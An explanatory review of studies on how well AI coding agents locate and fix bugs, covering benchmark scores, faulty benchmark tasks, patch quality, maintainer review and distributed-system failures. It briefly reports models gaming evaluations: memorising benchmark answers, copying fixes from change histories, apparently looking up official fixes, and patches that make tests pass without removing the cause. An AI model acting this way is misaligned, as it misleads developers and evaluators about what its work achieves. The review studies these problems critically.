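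Daxerer and colleagues' agents seldom chose the debugger either, using it in 0.2 to 6.2% of runs on rewritten programs when tools were optional. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 nearly always ran a short script instead, and Luna 6 usually answered without any tool. They still got most of the benefit. Encouraging Luna 6 to use the tools reduced its errors on rewritten programs from 3.3% to 1.2%, but it used 27 times as many tokens (the fragments of text providers use to measure a model's work) and its time per program rose from 7.5 to 47 seconds. Sol 6.1 used 18 times as many tokens under the same instruction and gained nothing. Without any tools, it was faster and more accurate than the other two models with them, so on programs like these, using a stronger model helps more than adding a debugger.

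### Finding the place in a large codebase

Researchers have built many tools that search a codebase before the repair begins and give the agent a list of suspicious places. Shi and colleagues tested six of them with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Three start from an issue report and three from a failing test.

The lists seem to have brought no general benefit. The repair rate fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of tool and model, by up to 4.45 points, and rose by 0.4 points in the other. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 17 falls are weaker evidence of harm than they look, because each model's three tools were compared with the same set of runs without a tool. If that set had a high repair rate by chance, all three tools would look bad.

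One reason is that the agents hardly needed the lists. Without a list, they opened a file that the developer had edited in 88.6 to 99.4% of attempts, and with one they did so slightly sooner. Wrong lists could make repair less successful. On the 106 bugs for which a tool called OrcaLoca gave GPT-5.6 Luna no correct location, the model's repair rate fell from 60.4% to 48.1%. Correct lists made little difference, partly because the bugs that were easy to locate were usually easy to fix. With lists, the agents used fewer tokens on repair in 16 of the 18 combinations, but in 13 the total went up because making the list also used tokens.

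Correct hints, which Shi and colleagues drew from the developers' patches, did more. These are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna resolved with the original issue reports and with the rewritten ones:

| Extra information | Original reports | Reports without location clues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 68.4 |
| Correct file | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Correct function or class | 76.2 | 73.0 |
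| Cause of the bug | 77.8 | 75.4 |
| Correct function or class, and cause | 80.0 | 81.4 |

Knowing the exact function or class cut the tokens used on repair by 27% with the original reports and by 39% with the rewritten ones. About a quarter of the tasks still went unsolved, so the location was not the obstacle in most of those failures. A description of the cause helped more than the location. Some of that advantage may be artificial, because a model wrote the descriptions after seeing the developer's patch. The model was told not to mention the fix, but a good description of a cause often hints at it. The advantage also disappeared on 221 harder bugs from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where fixes touch nearly four files on average. There, the correct function or class raised the solve rate from 50.2% to 53.8%, and adding the cause did not raise it further.

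Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *SHERLOC*, reported better results for a localisation tool of their own. It raised repair rates on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 4.39 points across five models and two harnesses. (Their headline figure of 5.95 points takes the better of two versions in each case, and one version relies on a judge that has seen the developer's patch, so nobody could use it on a new bug.)

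Unlike the tools that Shi and colleagues tested, SHERLOC gives the agent an explanation, a root cause and a suggested solution along with each location. When Tamoyan and colleagues removed these additions one at a time, performance fell most without the suggested solution. Much of the gain therefore comes from diagnosis and repair advice, which fits the results in the table above.

The agents also had more to gain from SHERLOC's findings. Shi and colleagues used the same model to locate a bug and to fix it, so the list contained little that the agent could not have found by itself. SHERLOC's findings came from Qwen3-235B, which put a correct file first for 88% of bugs, compared with 56% for one of the agents that received them. Weaker agents improved the most. Qwen3-Coder-30B went from 44.7% to 54.0% in one harness, but this gain vanished when a smaller model supplied the findings. MiniMax-M2.5,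 a stronger agent, lost four to five points.

### How far the near-perfect scores reach

The scores of 97 to 99.9% that Daxerer and colleagues report come from favourable conditions. The programs were short enough to read in full, and each came with a precise description of what it should do, including examples. The model was also told that there was exactly one bug. It never had to decide whether strange-looking code was intentional or whether to report nothing. Anyone searching code that no user has complained about regularly has to make both decisions.

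Scores for real projects are lower, although the available line-level figures come from older models. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a command line produced patches that covered the files the developer edited in 77.0% of cases, the functions in 61.6% and the lines in 47.0%. It resolved 55.0% of the tasks, so some of its successful patches must have changed other lines. The newer agents that Shi and colleagues tested opened the right file far more often, but opening a file is easier than recognising that the fault is in it.

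Locating the exact lines matters even when the right file is known. Tamoyan and colleagues looked at 371 bugs for which SHERLOC had identified all the correct files and no others. Agents fixed 82.5% of the bugs for which SHERLOC had also marked every section that the developer changed, and 59.9% of those for which it had missed some. Part of that difference is probably because easier bugs are simpler both to locate fully and to fix.

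Familiarity with the code also raises scores. In another test, Tamoyan and colleagues removed the model's access to the code and hid every file path in the issue report. The model still named the right file about 58% of the time, using the remaining text and its prior knowledge of the project. It scored 85% on scikit-learn, a very popular library, but only 33% on the less common pylint and seaborn. A model would lack this prior knowledge of a company's private code, though an agent that can search the code depends on it less. When the model had its search tools back and only the file paths were hidden, it scored 80%, about one point below its result with the full report.

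The planted mistakes were also simpler than many real ones. Four of the five kinds match patterns that account for about a quarter of the 73,013 Python bugs in an earlier collection. Other real bugs involve several statements, missing code or, in distributed systems, events on different machines. Daxerer and colleagues expect debuggers to be more useful in large projects, where a model may not be able to read all the relevant information at once, but they did not test this. Their experiment also included no human engineers, so it cannot show whether people would have found the same 610 mistakes as reliably.

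## Fixing a reported bug, and when a fix counts as correct

An agent's bug fix can be judged by running tests or by having people review it. Models have improved a lot on tests. The best model resolved under 2% of SWE-bench tasks in 2023, and by early 2026 the best resolved about 81% of a screened selection of those tasks. Human reviewers accept fewer fixes. In one study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

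### Scores from 2023 to late 2026

In the first SWE-bench experiments, models received a selection of files and wrote a patch in one go, without running any code. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By early 2025, the best models were resolving 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, according to *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Scores rose partly because the models were better, but also because they worked in harnesses that let them run commands and because SWE-bench Verified leaves out many faulty tasks that had held scores down.

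Progress on that benchmark then slowed. The top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Scores on SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI describes these tasks as feature changes, so the benchmark measures more than debugging.

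OpenAI no longer recommends either benchmark. When it released GPT-6 Astra in the second half of 2026, it published results on two others, DeepSWE and FrontierCode. These are the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, in per cent:

| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | FrontierCode 1.1 Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1 | 53.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7 | 47.5 | 60.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7 | 53.4 | 63.6 |
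| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9 | 53.5 | 64.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4 | 50.9 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8 | 43.6 | 56.3 |

The companies have since released stronger models. The ranking also depends heavily on the benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash almost ties with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but trails it by nearly ten points on FrontierCode Main. These benchmarks use different tasks from SWE-bench, so a score of 53% on one of them does not mean that models have got worse since they reached 81% on SWE-bench.

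### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after reviewing the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a capable engineer.

In 49 of these tasks the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. One issue report is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the report, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. SWE-bench had a filter for this problem, but the task got through. In another 26 tasks the tests were too wide. For example, a developer of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed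 three issues in one pull request, and the tests check all three although the task describes only one. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that only 5 to 10% of tasks are flawed. OpenAI's figure is more detailed, and it is a minimum because nobody audited the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Some of those may have tests that accept bad patches.

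Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 19 agents and found 12 simple-looking tasks that none of them solved, even though the best agent found the right file every time. Faulty tests might also explain some of these failures. The 12 tasks had an average of 2.4 fail-to-pass tests, compared with 1.2 for equally small tasks that every agent solved, which is what one would expect if the extra tests check behavior that the bug report leaves out. But some of the 12 are hard because the fix requires understanding how the surrounding code works. For example, on high-resolution screens, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution and keeps the original value elsewhere. When a user saved a figure, the program stored the doubled value, so each round of saving and loading doubled it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The fix takes three lines, but whoever writes it has to know that Matplotlib also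 keeps the original value, and why.

If a sixth of the tasks are close to impossible, a model that scores 81% can improve very little without prior knowledge of the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue report did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model had apparently learned this from Django's release notes during training.

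To see how often models had memorized the answers, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models for up to 15 turns on each task. All three had memorized some. GPT-5.2 reproduced a developer's fix when given a fragment of the issue report. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix when given little more than the task's identification number. Memorization helps most on tasks that are unfair to anyone who hasn't seen the fix, because the fix contains details the tests require, such as a function name.

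OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation within months. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate check of the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

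A score of 80.3% is surprising on such a benchmark, because it amounts to about 587 tasks and only about 512 are sound. At least 75 of the successes must have come on broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of them, since the engineers found that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that let incomplete fixes pass. In other cases a model must have guessed the missing requirements, known them already or looked them up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

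Some of these flaws raise scores and others lower them, so a rise of six points on SWE-bench Verified may not reflect any improvement in debugging. The flaws are too small to account for a rise from 2% to 81%.

### Several bugs in a row

SWE-bench restores the original code before every task, whereas developers fixing related bugs work on top of their own earlier changes, including the bad ones. *CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under the same condition. It contains 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, grouped into 100 chains in which the fixes touch overlapping code. Seven models worked through the chains twice, once with the developers' correct fixes to all earlier bugs in place and once on top of their own earlier changes.

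The average success rate per bug was 58.9% with correct earlier fixes and 36.5% with the agents' own. The results for GPT-5.5, averaged over three ways of managing its working memory, show where the loss occurs:

| Earlier bugs fixed by | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| The agent | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

The first row shows that later bugs are no harder in themselves. GPT-5.5 fixed every bug in about 23% of chains, so roughly four fifths of its successes on a third bug came in chains where it had already fixed the first two. An agent that misses one bug seldom fixes a later one. Keeping the whole conversation from one bug to the next raised GPT-5.5's score by nearly five points but barely helped the other six models.

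Jin and colleagues looked at 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. They traced some of these failures to a single file, where the earlier patch had left out necessary changes about nine times as often as it had made unnecessary ones. In MONAI, a medical imaging library, the developer's fix to one bug covered five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the issue report. It later made the right change for the next bug, but a test still failed because the other three files were out of date. In Amaranth, a hardware design toolkit, an agent instead rewrote three files unrelated to the bug, and the next fix then failed all eight of its tests.

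The omissions may not all be the agent's fault. A developer's patch often includes preparation for later work that nobody requested in an issue report, and a later test may depend on it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this causes some failures, so the drop from 58.9% to 36.5% probably overstates the damage agents do to a codebase. They also chose chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code, so 58.9% is a poor guide to success on bugs in general.

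### Requirements that nobody wrote down

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) examined the gap between what people write in a report and what they expect. The 163 tasks, 113 of them bug fixes, come from recent changes to 31 Python and Java projects and do not overlap with earlier benchmarks. In one task, the data-cleaning program OpenRefine strips spaces from tab-separated files even when the user has switched that option off. The fix must not change how OpenRefine handles comma-separated files, which the report doesn't mention. A typical task has between four and five such unstated requirements.

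Zhou and colleagues paired three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models and ran each pair twice on every task. On average, the pairs resolved 31.5% of tasks. The best pair, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%, and the worst, Codex with MiniMax M3, resolved 17.8%. The paper does not give separate results for bug fixes. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, but not the strongest models Anthropic and OpenAI had released.

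For each failure, another model compared the agent's work with a list of the unstated requirements and a reference plan, and identified the first stage that went wrong. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases. For most pairs, the most common cause was a missed requirement, which accounted for 24.5 to 46.0% of all runs. Plans made with Claude Code covered 79.7% of the reference points about where to make the change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and 41.6% of those about what to preserve and check. This agrees with the evidence that agents find the right file much more easily than they work out what to do there.

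Part of the low score may have the same origin as OpenAI's "wide" tests. Some of the unstated requirements may record one developer's preference, because Zhou and colleagues derived them from the developer's patch and discussion as well as from the code, though two of the researchers checked every item. Models do far better when a description leaves nothing out. On SWEeper-Bench, covered in the section on bugs that nobody has reported, they repair fully described bugs nearly perfectly.

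### Four standards for a fix

All the scores so far are based only on whether the patch passes the tests. A software team usually also wants the patch to remove the root cause, change nothing else, and be acceptable to the people who maintain the code.

A patch for Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs, shows how the first two can come apart. The toolkit passed text from users to a component that evaluates expressions, and a carefully written expression could make the computer run an attacker's commands. In simplified form, the faulty line and two possible patches look like this:

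```
evaluate(user_text)               # faulty
evaluate(escape(user_text))       # patch A
evaluate_restricted(user_text)    # patch B
```

Patch A neutralises certain characters before the evaluator sees them. The known attack needs those characters, so a test that repeats the attack now passes. But the evaluator can still run commands, so an attacker who finds an expression without those characters can still exploit it. Patch B replaces the evaluator with one that cannot run commands. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 often produced patches like A, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026).

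Patch A might also fail the other two standards. It could alter harmless text that contains the same characters, and a maintainer who knew about the restricted evaluator would probably ask for the evaluator instead.

### Removing the root cause

The Spring AI bug was one of six in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet from a research unit at 1Password, the password manager company. The other five were in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. All six are vulnerabilities, bugs that an attacker can exploit. The researchers chose serious ones that needed changes in several places. All had become public between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes in training.

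The two models worked in three ways: writing a patch in one go, revising it with the help of an automatic check, or exploring freely. Nine prompts for each vulnerability varied the style of the request and the quality of the information, and some of them contained wrong explanations of the cause. With 20 attempts per combination, this produced 6,480 patches. The researchers threw out 400 because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix. The rest divided as follows:

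| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability fixed, other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Vulnerability fixed, other behaviour changed | 20.1% |
| Vulnerability still there, new one added, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were fragile like patch A, because they blocked the route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. Keith Hoodlet, who led the unit, said that about 17% remained after removing fragile patches, as quoted in eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*. In the quotation, this is 17% of the clean fixes, but the figure is consistent with the others only if it is 17% of all patches, since two thirds of 26% is about 17%.

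FLAWED has drawn harsh criticism. The two models graded the patches themselves, and the researchers averaged their grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points out that the paper admits this grading missed most of the defects. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, lists arithmetic errors in the paper and relevant earlier research it ignores, and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits has also called the benchmark misleading. If the grading did miss defects, the real rate of clean fixes is lower than 26%. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust. The averages also mix reasonable working conditions with deliberately bad ones, and the success rate varied a great deal between the six vulnerabilities.

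Models did better in a smaller test by giovannigatti (2026), which asked five of them to fix 20 real vulnerabilities. The best, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 50% of attempts, or 60% under the most favourable condition. Five of the automatic checks used for grading at first rejected valid fixes, and correcting those checks raised each model's score by three to seven points. Automatic checks can also accept fixes that are wrong. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports research in which AI tools stopped a program from crashing without fixing the bug, a difference that benchmark scores often don't reflect.

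Engineers also write patches like A. In Böhme and colleagues' experiment, about one human patch in seven suppressed the symptom or fixed only part of the problem. That is much lower than the failure rate in FLAWED, but the experiment used ordinary bugs, while 1Password picked its six for their difficulty. Engineers may also do poorly on vulnerabilities like these. According to flyingpenguin, the developers' own first fixes were defective in both projects where this could be checked.

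### Changing nothing else

A model can also fix a bug by rewriting the code around it. The program can still pass its tests, but somebody has to review every changed line, and each one may introduce a new bug. Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, measured how much of a model's editing was necessary. They had models plant one to four single-line bugs in short programs, so they knew which lines needed to change, and then told nine models to repair the programs with as few edits as possible.

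They used two measures. Recall is the share of the planted bugs that the model fixed. To check one bug, a program combines the model's edit for that bug with the correct fixes for all the others and runs the tests. Precision is the share of the model's edited lines that a fix needed. If a program has two faulty lines and the model repairs both but changes five lines in total, its recall is 100% and its precision is 40%. (The scoring is slightly more lenient than this. It accepts up to two extra lines per bug if the model's version of the fix doesn't work without them.)

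| Model | Programs that pass the tests | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 83.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 81.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 77.2% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 71.2% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 71.7% | 39.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed the most tests, followed closely by GPT-5.1-Codex, but more than half of the lines they changed did not need changing. Anyone choosing a model by its test results would miss this. Zhu and colleagues removed 1,840 of their 7,591 programs because at least seven of the nine models had repaired them perfectly, so the figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. The models also date from 2025.

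Over-editing may matter less in large projects. A model can rewrite a 20-line program in a few seconds, and the result usually works, but no agent can rewrite a codebase of 400,000 lines. On ChainSWE, agents caused far more trouble by changing too little. In FLAWED, though, 44% of the patches that fixed the vulnerability also changed the program's behavior in other ways, such as rejecting valid input along with malicious input. Counting changed lines will not detect this, because a patch can do it in very few lines.

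Nobody seems to have measured the precision of human patches in the same way. About a fifth of the patches in Böhme and colleagues' experiment broke something that had worked before. Developers also don't always keep their changes minimal. The SymPy pull request that fixed three issues at once would score badly as a fix for the one the benchmark describes.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 AI patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They could either accept it or request changes and explain why.

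The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, mixed in with the models' patches. The projects had accepted all 47 years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Evidently, reviewers disagree about what is good enough, or a project's standards change over time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. On average, the maintainers' scores were 35 points below the test scores before this adjustment and about 24 points below after it.

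Some of the rejected patches passed every test but did not fix the reported problem. Others broke code elsewhere, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would have failed the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet now passed and had only stylistic faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the style, and GPT-5's style was noticeably weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

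An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had similar results. On 18 tasks from two large projects, agents often wrote code that worked but needed more effort before anyone could use it, because it lacked tests or was badly formatted or written. These tasks were much bigger than those in the later study, with human solutions changing over 500 lines on average rather than 17.

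The comparison favours the humans in some ways and the agents in another. The human patches were finished work, and most developers revise in response to comments before a project accepts their code, while each agent had one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and a real project would often require them. The 68% is still useful because it means that a model whose patches were all as good as these developers' would have had about a third of them sent back.

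It is uncertain whether the gap is closing. Acceptance rates rose about ten points a year more slowly than test scores. Without GPT-5, which was not the leading model when it came out, the difference shrinks to about four points a year and is not statistically significant. *Are LLMs not getting better?* questions whether the acceptance rates in METR's data are rising at all. Five models are too few to settle the question, and all are at least a year old.

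### Whether better instructions and review would help

METR expects that better prompts would remove many of the faults, especially poor style and disregard for a project's conventions, and it does not regard its result as a limit on what models can do. That expectation is plausible, since the agents had no instructions about style and the conventions are usually written down in the project. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, it told the model to read the project's instructions, reuse existing code and avoid unrelated clean-up, and described the goal as "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI has not published a score without these instructions, so their effect is unknown.

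Telling models to meet the other standards has had mixed results. For the Precise Debugging Benchmark, Zhu and colleagues explicitly asked for minimal edits, but precision reached at most 72%. They also gave models up to three attempts, and in some runs showed them the tests and error messages. More programs passed, but precision stayed the same or fell because the models tended to respond to a failed test with another broad rewrite.

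In FLAWED, 31% of patches were clean when the prompt contained only verified facts about the vulnerability and how to fix it, compared with 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the remedy. Giving an agent an unchecked diagnosis that turns out to be wrong could therefore roughly halve the chance of a clean patch. Even with accurate information, more than two thirds of patches were not clean.

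The other remedy is to check patches more thoroughly before relying on them. In its response to 1Password, Anthropic recommended that teams verify a patch by running the program instead of reading the code, and that experts in the software make the final decision. An attempt in FLAWED cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8, so a team could afford to generate many patches and keep the best. Those prices do not include confirming that a patch closes every route to the vulnerability without affecting the rest of the program, which takes much more work. 1Password acknowledges that its default settings and cost limits may have limited the models' performance, and suggests testing whether stronger verification changes the results.

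Experiments on ordinary bugs have yet to let agents revise their patches after review, as human developers do. The human patches that METR used as its baseline had already been through that process. METR proposes timing how long agents and people each take to produce a finished patch. Such a study would also have to count the reviewer's hours, since an agent that succeeds on its fifth attempt may have taken more of a maintainer's time than the fix was worth.

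## Diagnosing failures in distributed and live systems

AI models find nearly all the mistakes planted in short programs, but they do worse when a failure involves several machines. In a test published in November 2026 that covered 120 such failures, the best model found an average of 73% of the faulty code. The best models score 100% when they only have to pick the recent change that broke a service, but no engineers took either test for comparison.

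### Why these failures are harder

A distributed system is a group of programs on several machines that work together over a network, such as a database that keeps copies of its data in three places. The machine that shows a failure often isn't the one running the faulty code. Developers can rarely pause every machine to inspect them all, so they rely on logs (messages that programs write as they run) and on measurements such as response times, which cover only what somebody decided in advance to record. The outcome can also depend on which of two messages arrives first, so the same steps may fail once and then work for a week. This weakens the two-run experiment that Zeller considers proof of a cause, because a run may avoid the failure by chance.

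*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on repairing 60 bugs from 13 distributed systems, given only the code and a description of the symptom. The models fixed 67.9% of the bugs confined to one running program, 48.0% of those involving several, and 31.0% of those that depended on timing or on the rules machines use to coordinate. Scores on ordinary bugs poorly predicted scores on this last and hardest group of 31 bugs. Six of the models were within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but their scores on the hardest group spanned 42 points.

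### Two withdrawals from one account

Timing bugs also occur within a single program if it runs several sequences of instructions, called threads, at the same time. Li (2025), in *Find Bugs in Concurrent Programs*, gives the example of a bank account with a balance of 100. In simplified form:

```
withdraw(amount):
    if balance >= amount:
        balance = balance - amount
```

Suppose two threads each try to withdraw 100. If one finishes before the other starts, the second finds an empty account and does nothing. But the steps can also overlap:

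| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the balance: enough | | 100 |
| 2 | | Checks the balance: enough | 100 |
| 3 | Subtracts 100 | | 0 |
| 4 | | Subtracts 100 | −100 |

A developer who steps through one thread at a time will never see this failure. A lock fixes it by making the second thread wait until the first has both checked the balance and subtracted from it. Making the balance "atomic" would stop warnings from tools that look for unprotected reads and writes, but it protects only each single read or write, so both threads could still check the balance before either subtracts.

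Rerunning the program is a weak test. If the bad order comes up on average once in a thousand runs, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in a thousand runs. A developer who suspects the gap between the check and the subtraction can insert a pause there, which makes the failure very likely. Li also describes tools that control the threads and systematically try different orders.

*ConcurBugBench* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, is designed to test models on bugs of this kind. It has nearly 200 real bugs from Go, Rust, C and C++ programs, and it separately scores finding the bug, writing a test that triggers it reliably, and repairing it without creating new problems, such as threads that wait for each other forever. A timing bug may not cause a crash, so each bug needs its own oracle, a check that detects the wrong behaviour. In July 2026 DAPLab was still checking these oracles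 and had published no results.

### 120 real failures

*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested diagnosis separately from repair. Its 120 bugs come from 11 widely used systems, including Kafka, Kubernetes and Elasticsearch, and cover five programming languages. The agent received the original report, any attached logs and the pre-fix code, and had to identify the file, function and line numbers of the code blocks that caused the failure. It was instructed to avoid long tests and networked services, so it mostly had to work by reading.

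To create the answer key, three people studied each bug and its fix and marked the smallest amount of code that explained the failure. They marked 219 blocks with a median length of four lines. Nearly half of the bugs involve more than one block, and about a quarter involve several files. For 82 bugs, the report does not name the faulty function, and for 75 bugs, there is no usable stack trace (the list of function calls in progress when a program crashed).

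The main score is coverage, the share of the marked blocks that the agent found, allowing an error of a few lines. Precision is the share of the blocks the agent identified that were correct. Each model tried every bug three times. The table shows averages with mini-SWE-agent, and the last column counts bugs on which a model's coverage varied by more than 20 points between attempts.

| Model | Files found (%) | Blocks found (%) | Precision (%) | Unstable bugs (of 120) |
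|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 72.6 | 46.0 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5 | 71.8 | 49.0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2 | 70.0 | 37.3 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0 | 66.6 | 41.6 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.9 | 63.2 | 42.7 | 25 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 62.0 | 40.2 | 22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 49.2 | 33 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 79.7 | 61.1 | 38.7 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.7 | 59.5 | 45.5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.4 | 59.2 | 34.6 | 36 |
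| Hunyuan3 | 74.1 | 54.8 | 41.3 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7 | 50.8 | 54.5 | 26 |
| o4-mini | 64.2 | 42.1 | 37.3 | 33 |

The top three are too close to rank. At least half of the blocks that even these three named were not part of the cause, so an engineer would have to work out which ones were. GPT-5.2-Codex found a similar share of the blocks in two harnesses, about 50% in Codex CLI and 51% in OpenCode, but in OpenCode it named fewer blocks and was right more often.

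The wording of the bug report made a large difference, as it does for ordinary bugs. Among bugs without a usable stack trace, GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the blocks when the report named a faulty function and 65.6% when it named neither function nor file. The hardest cases seem to be seven bugs whose stack trace pointed to a different component and whose report named none of the faulty code. On those bugs, 12 of the 17 combinations of model and harness found less than 40% of the blocks.

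A score of 100% is not a realistic target, because people disagree about where a cause begins and ends. In the 51 bugs for which separate markings are available from before the three people settled their differences, they found only 86% of each other's blocks, even though they had all seen the fix. Some of the models' "misses" are also reasonable answers. When Jiang and colleagues had two AI models review a sample, both accepted 4.5% of the missed blocks as correctly located, which would raise the average score by about two points. The models also ran at medium reasoning effort and might do better at a higher setting. But the benchmark leaves out bugs with vague reports or sprawling fixes, which are probably harder.

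A good diagnosis seems to help with the repair. In a small trial on six bugs, an agent with a high-scoring diagnosis edited the faulty code in 9 of 18 attempts. It did so in 2 of 18 without a diagnosis, and in none of 18 with one that missed the cause.

### Tunnel vision and inconsistent searches

Jiang and colleagues identify two recurring faults. They call the first "tunnel vision", in which an agent settles early on a plausible explanation and keeps building on it. One example comes from ZooKeeper, which keeps the same data on several servers. Server C saves a new record to disk, but servers A and B restart before they receive it. A and B choose a leader and carry on without the record. When C restarts, it reloads the record from disk and has data that the others lack.

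The report on this bug discusses how the servers choose a leader, and many agents looked only at the leader-election and synchronisation code. The fault is in the server's shutdown function, which keeps an old copy of the database in memory. In one attempt, GPT-5.3-Codex searched for terms about retained data and synchronisation, and blamed the synchronisation code. In another, it also searched for "shutdown" and found the fault.

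The second fault is that models use tools inconsistently, and small differences between commands lead the same model to different parts of the code. On another ZooKeeper bug, Hunyuan3 searched the logs for messages about leader elections in one attempt and for errors and exceptions in another. Only the second search led it to the cause.

The statistics for tunnel vision are less convincing than the examples. Agents ended up blaming code outside the first two files they had opened in only 26 of 124 recorded runs. Nine of those 26 runs succeeded (35%), compared with 71 of the other 98 (72%). But an agent that opens the right file first has no reason to move on, and the lower success rate could simply mean that agents start in the wrong place on harder bugs. Most of the runs used OpenCode, which ran only GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini in the main experiment, so they are weak evidence about the newest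 models.

Inconsistency between attempts explains only a small part of what the best models missed. If someone could always pick the best of three attempts, GPT-6 Astra's coverage would rise from 72.6% to 76.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 71.8% to 78.4%.

### When agents get more evidence

Missing evidence may explain more of the failures. Yan and colleagues repeated their repair test with short notes on each bug, containing material such as logs, stack traces and pointers to suspicious code. On the 31 hardest bugs, average success rose from 31.0% to 50.0%. GPT-5.4 went from 41.9% to 67.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 51.6% to 64.5%. The largest gain was on timing bugs, from 30% to 75%, though there were only four of them. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the logs and traces from that of the pointers to code.

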